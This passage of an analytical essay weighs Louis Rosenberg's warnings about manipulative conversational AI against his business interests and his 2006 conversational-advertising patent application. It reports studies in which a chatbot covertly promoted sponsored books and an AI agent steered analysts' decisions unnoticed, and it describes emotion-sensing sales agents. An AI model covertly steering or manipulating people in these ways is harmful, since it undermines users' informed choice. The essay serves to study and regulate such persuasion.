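The AI persuaders in these experiments worked entirely in text, without a camera or microphone. Their success shows that AI can beat experts without sensing emotion, but not how much sensing emotion would add. Noticing a customer's boredom before the customer mentioned it might help a system a great deal. It might also not help at all, because people in a conversation tend to say what bothers them, as Rosenberg's imaginary car buyer did when he brought up the price.

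In their 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues leave spoken and face-to-face persuasion to future research, but they mention two earlier findings that lower expectations for it. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. Both findings are about what a human speaker or listener can convey, so they don't address Rosenberg's concern about what a machine can detect.

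An experiment could settle the matter by having every participant talk to the same AI by video, with the camera on, and dividing them at random into three groups:

- In one group, the AI receives live readings of the participant's face and voice.
- In another, it receives no readings.
- In the last, it receives readings recorded from somebody else, so it changes tactics just as often but for no good reason.

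In all three groups the AI would draw on the same stock of checked claims and use them at the same rate, so only the choice, order and delivery of its arguments could differ. Participants would then decide whether to spend real money, and the researchers would ask about their opinions immediately and again some months later. If the AI did better with a participant's own readings than with a stranger's, Rosenberg would be right that sensing emotion makes a machine more persuasive. Equal results would mean that the readings did not help the AI persuade, even if they were accurate.

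The experiment would have to be large to detect a benefit as small as that of personalisation. The comparison between the restricted AI and the coached debaters used between 1,000 and 1,400 conversations on each side, and its margin of error, about 1.6 pp either way, was still too wide for that. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, cutting it to 0.4 pp would take sixteen times as many, or around 20,000 in each group. A smaller trial could still show whether emotion sensing has an effect as large as Rosenberg fears.

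### What a ban would reach

Rosenberg's suggested ban on emotion tracking would not have affected any of the AI systems that beat the debaters and canvassers, so it does not address the persuasion that researchers have measured. It makes more sense as a precaution. Governments would find it easier to forbid emotion tracking before advertisers come to depend on it, and people may reasonably object to software monitoring their pupils even if it doesn't influence what they buy.

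His broader ban on closing the loop would also cover text conversations, but much persuasion would still be possible. In the 2025 comparison, a short message that could not react to its reader was about two thirds as effective as a full conversation. A company could still send millions of such messages under the ban.

The limit on length and speed was the restriction that brought AI down to human level, cutting its effect by 4.2 pp. Applying such a limit to every chatbot would be unreasonable, since people often want a long answer quickly. Regulators could consider it for political and sales agents, but they would first need evidence that it reduces AI's influence on purchases and votes as well as on opinions. Rules on accuracy would address a different harm. They might stop an agent from persuading people with falsehoods, which listeners are bad at spotting, but an agent with enough true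 claims could still persuade them.

Rosenberg has also called for visible marks on virtual advertising. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested similar labels with people choosing an e-book. They secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent with a chatbot instructed to promote those books. Adding clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning beforehand lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

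Regulators also cannot count on people to notice what has influenced them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial at Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a policy recommendation. The case concerned a fictional farming co-operative and its advisory programme, according to *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026). Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, but only 15 per cent of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. They had little reason to resist because either option was defensible, and people spending their own money might be warier. Still, a regulator that waited for complaints would probably miss most cases,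 so it would need to see the instructions that companies give their agents.

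## Do Rosenberg's business interests weaken his warnings?

Rosenberg sells technology meant to make groups of people more intelligent. If the public comes to fear machines that think without us, his product looks like protection, so he stands to gain from a fear he encourages.

No published critic appears to have made this charge against Rosenberg by name. Bye came close when he noted that Rosenberg runs an AI company while opposing AI, but he was complaining about inconsistency, not profit. In VentureBeat's *Is AI alien invasion imminent*, senior editor Sharon Goldman wrote that Rosenberg's 2022 alien essay had earned "massive online traffic", helped by its "SEO-friendly title" and "breathless opener". She was describing what gets clicks, and VentureBeat also benefited from the traffic.

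Bender and Hanna's charge that "AI" is a marketing term does concern profit. In the passage Bye quotes for Voices of VR, they say people use the term to gain from others believing that their technology is like a human. Rosenberg fits this description only loosely, because he sells a defence against the powerful machine mind he describes, not the mind itself. But he presented the danger and the defence together for several years, which raises the question of his business interests even though nobody has pressed it.

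### What Unanimous AI sells

Swarm AI, which the company first presented in 2015, lets people in different places agree on an answer in real time. Credit Suisse has used it to predict stock markets, and Disney to predict which films will succeed. Its best-known success came in 2016, when a reporter challenged the company to name the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby in order. The swarm got all four right, and the reporter's $20 bet paid $11,000. The company couldn't have picked out a lucky prediction afterwards, because the reporter set the challenge before the race, but this was only one race.

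The newer product, Hyperchat AI, dates from 2023. It uses AI agents to connect conversations among people, so that a group too large for a single discussion can deliberate together. A platform built on it lets up to 250 people take part by text, voice or video. In *Louis Rosenberg*, a profile of its founder, Unanimous AI describes its aim as "Collective Superintelligence" and lists Fortune 500 companies, the United Nations and the US Air Force among the users of Swarm AI.

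Some of the company's patents, listed in TREA's *Louis B. Rosenberg*, have "closed-loop" in their titles, which sounds awkward for a man who wants to ban closing the loop around users. A feedback loop isn't harmful in itself, though. In a swarm, people react to one another to find an answer that nobody has chosen for them, whereas in the AI manipulation problem a sponsor has chosen the answer beforehand.

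### The alien and the hive mind

Rosenberg linked his warnings about AI to his company's product almost from the company's start. Danaylov (2015), in *Unanimous AI CEO Dr. Louis Rosenberg on Human Swarming*, introduced an interview by asking how humans could ever push back against artificial intelligence. Danaylov summarized Rosenberg's answer as saying that human swarming might "buy us some time".

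The clearest example is Rosenberg's guest post for the business magazine D/SRUPTION. His company republished the opening on its site as *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind*. He begins with his usual alien, which he reveals to be the first sentient AI and which can infiltrate our computer networks. He asks how we can avoid being "intellectually outmatched by our own creation" if we can't stop it or count on it to be friendly.

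Rosenberg's remedy is swarm intelligence. He suggests looking for protection to birds, fish and bees, which combine what each animal knows into a system smarter than any of them alone. The republished passage, which opens with the end of human dominance, closes with this suggestion and doesn't mention regulation, safety research or a ban. It doesn't name Swarm AI either, but the company makes the connection directly below. It tells readers that every week it brings together "swarms of regular people just like you" and invites them to sign up to help predict sports results.

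Rosenberg followed the same order at TEDxKC in August 2017. Startland News described the hive mind as "his solution", one that would make people quick-witted enough to fend off AI and help them tackle poverty and inequality. The event's notice, TEDxKC's *Louis Rosenberg*, said the technology may be "our best defense against the emerging dangers of AI". *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Hive Mind'*, the notice for a talk to the 4A's, an association of American advertising agencies, uses almost the same words but attributes the danger to "traditional AI". The shared wording probably came from Rosenberg or his company, since two separate organisers are unlikely to have chosen it independently.

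Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, did not always rely on his warning about AI as an alien mind. When it described his London talk in *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind* (2017), it left out the threat and praised him for focusing on how intelligent people are.

One reply to the charge is that Rosenberg's worry came before his product. A Forbes profile (2019), which his company hosts in translation, traced Swarm AI to a concern about existing AI that he had held for 30 years. In his 2023 essay for Imagining the Digital Future, he wrote that "over the last decade" he had found the alien comparison the most effective way to convey the risks. That would date the comparison to about 2013, a year before he founded the company. Both accounts depend on his own memory, though. The order also matters less than it seems, because someone who builds a defence out of sincere fear may then find the danger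 easier to believe in.

Rosenberg's recommendations are better evidence of whether his business interests shape his warnings than his own recollections are. By 2023 he was calling for regulation of manipulative AI and a worldwide ban on research towards sentience, and neither would require anyone to buy anything from Unanimous AI. The author's note to *Prepare for arrival*, his 2022 essay on AI as an alien mind, also discloses that he is the company's founder and chief executive.

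### The conversational advertising application

The manipulation warning has a more awkward history because Rosenberg once tried to patent something close to the system he warns about. He filed a provisional application in June 2005 and a full one in March 2006. The US patent office published the full application that December as *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*, with his company Outland Research as its owner.

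Advertisers paid for free television and radio, but audiences could avoid the commercials by leaving the room, muting the sound or fast-forwarding. Rosenberg's solution was to pay people to talk to an advertisement.

An automated agent, a voice alone or an animated character, would describe a product such as a car and ask the user questions. Software would recognise the answers and choose what to say next from a stock of scripted passages, each marked for the kind of person it suited. A user in Florida would hear about the car's air conditioning, and a user in Canada about how it handled in snow. An elderly man from rural Texas would hear a slow male voice with a Texan accent. The user's profile could also include income, politics, medical conditions and temperament.

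The system would then measure how fully the user was taking part. It could count the minutes, the words spoken and the questions asked, and a camera could check for a smile after a joke or a nod in reply to a question. Only sensible answers would count, so a user asked for a favourite car colour would keep accumulating time by saying "green" but not by saying "yes". The user could spend the reward units earned on films, music or television programmes.

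The design has a counterpart for each of the four steps in Rosenberg's later warning, although the match is looser at the third.

| Step in the 2023 warning | Counterpart in the 2006 application |
|---|---|
| Influence the user | The agent promotes a product in a voice and with arguments that suit the user's profile. |
| Sense the reaction | Microphones pick up the user's answers, and cameras can track eye movements, smiles and nods. |
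| Adjust tactics to persuade better | Answers determine the next scripted passage. The software also records which look, accent, tone or "conversing strategy" holds the user's interest for longer. |
| Repeat to build influence | The agent uses whatever worked more often in later conversations. |

Rosenberg warns about a loop designed to change what someone believes or buys, but the one in his application is designed to keep someone taking part. He proposed to judge an advertisement by its users' average level of participation. He didn't claim that the system would maximise persuasion, and he included no way to measure whether anyone bought the car. The system would use smiles and nods mainly to help calculate the reward, and smiles that earn rewards are not reliable evidence that an advertisement has persuaded anyone. Unlike the man in Rosenberg's coffeehouse, the user would also know that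 this was advertising, could watch a running tally of the reward and could leave at any time.

The difference is still fairly small in engineering terms. An advertiser pays for attention in the hope of sales. If the system scored conversations by purchases instead of participation, and a language model replaced the scripts, the result would be very close to the sales agent in Rosenberg's 2023 paper. In *Conversational Agents*, a later guide in the online library of the XR Guild, he suggests banning the storage of data on how individual people respond to different conversational styles, which is the same data his own 2006 system would have recorded.

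He seems never to have obtained the patent. RPX's patent database record, *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*, shows no grant. The application is also missing from *Google Picks Up Hardware and Media Patents from Outland Research*, which lists 12 granted patents and two applications that passed to Google in August 2011. That list is probably complete, because Patent Leaderboard's two entries for him, one under a variant of his name, also add up to 12 Outland grants. Even if he had obtained the patent, it would normally have expired in March 2026, 20 years after the full filing. So there is no sign that he earns anything from conversational advertising.

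Rosenberg could have been more open about this history. In his 2023 paper, he cites the provisional filing, but only as one of two sources for his definition of conversational AI. Readers who check the references will find his name on the filing, but he never mentions in the text that he had once proposed using such agents to advertise. The paper lists his affiliation with Unanimous AI and contains no conflict-of-interest statement.

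### Conflict or inside knowledge?

An unfriendly reader could conclude that Rosenberg tried to own automated sales talk and objected to it only when larger companies looked ready to build it. Inventors also tend to think highly of their inventions, so he may overrate what his could do. A friendlier reader would see someone who understands the temptation firsthand. By 2006 he had worked out that an advertiser would want cameras, personal profiles and a record of what works on each person, and he now argues against letting advertisers have them.

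The friendlier reading fits the facts better, since he apparently has no patent to protect and wants to prohibit part of what he designed. The patent application shows that at least one commercially minded engineer wanted to build such a system, which supports his forecast that companies will try. But it doesn't report a trial, so it can't show that the system would work.

His proposed ban on feedback loops, which he repeats in *Worried About AI*, an article for CEPA, wouldn't obviously help his company either. It would mainly hurt advertising platforms. *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all expanding their AI advertising. Unanimous AI sells forecasts and group discussions, so it would be unlikely to pick up the business they lost. The ban might even cause it some trouble, because Hyperchat's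 agents work inside people's conversations, and a regulator might have to decide whether carrying an argument from one group to another counts as persuasion.

Others share Rosenberg's worry about this kind of advertising. Tang and Shin warn that chatbots can influence purchases through undisclosed personalised advertising, and *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) examines the risks of advertising in conversational search.

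The alien warning is more open to suspicion because it favours his product. That interest is a reason to check the claim, but it is not evidence that the claim is false. A locksmith who gains from fear of burglary may be right about the risk, though his customers would still be wise to get a second opinion on how many locks they need.

Independent warnings about the danger are easy to find. Hinton and Christiano both warn of AI systems that people may be unable to control, and neither sells swarm technology. The claim that swarms are our best defence has no such support. It comes from Rosenberg, his company and the notices for his talks, and the evidence behind it is mostly about forecasting. Predicting horse races correctly doesn't show that a group of people could outthink a superintelligence, let alone stop one that had already got into their computer networks.
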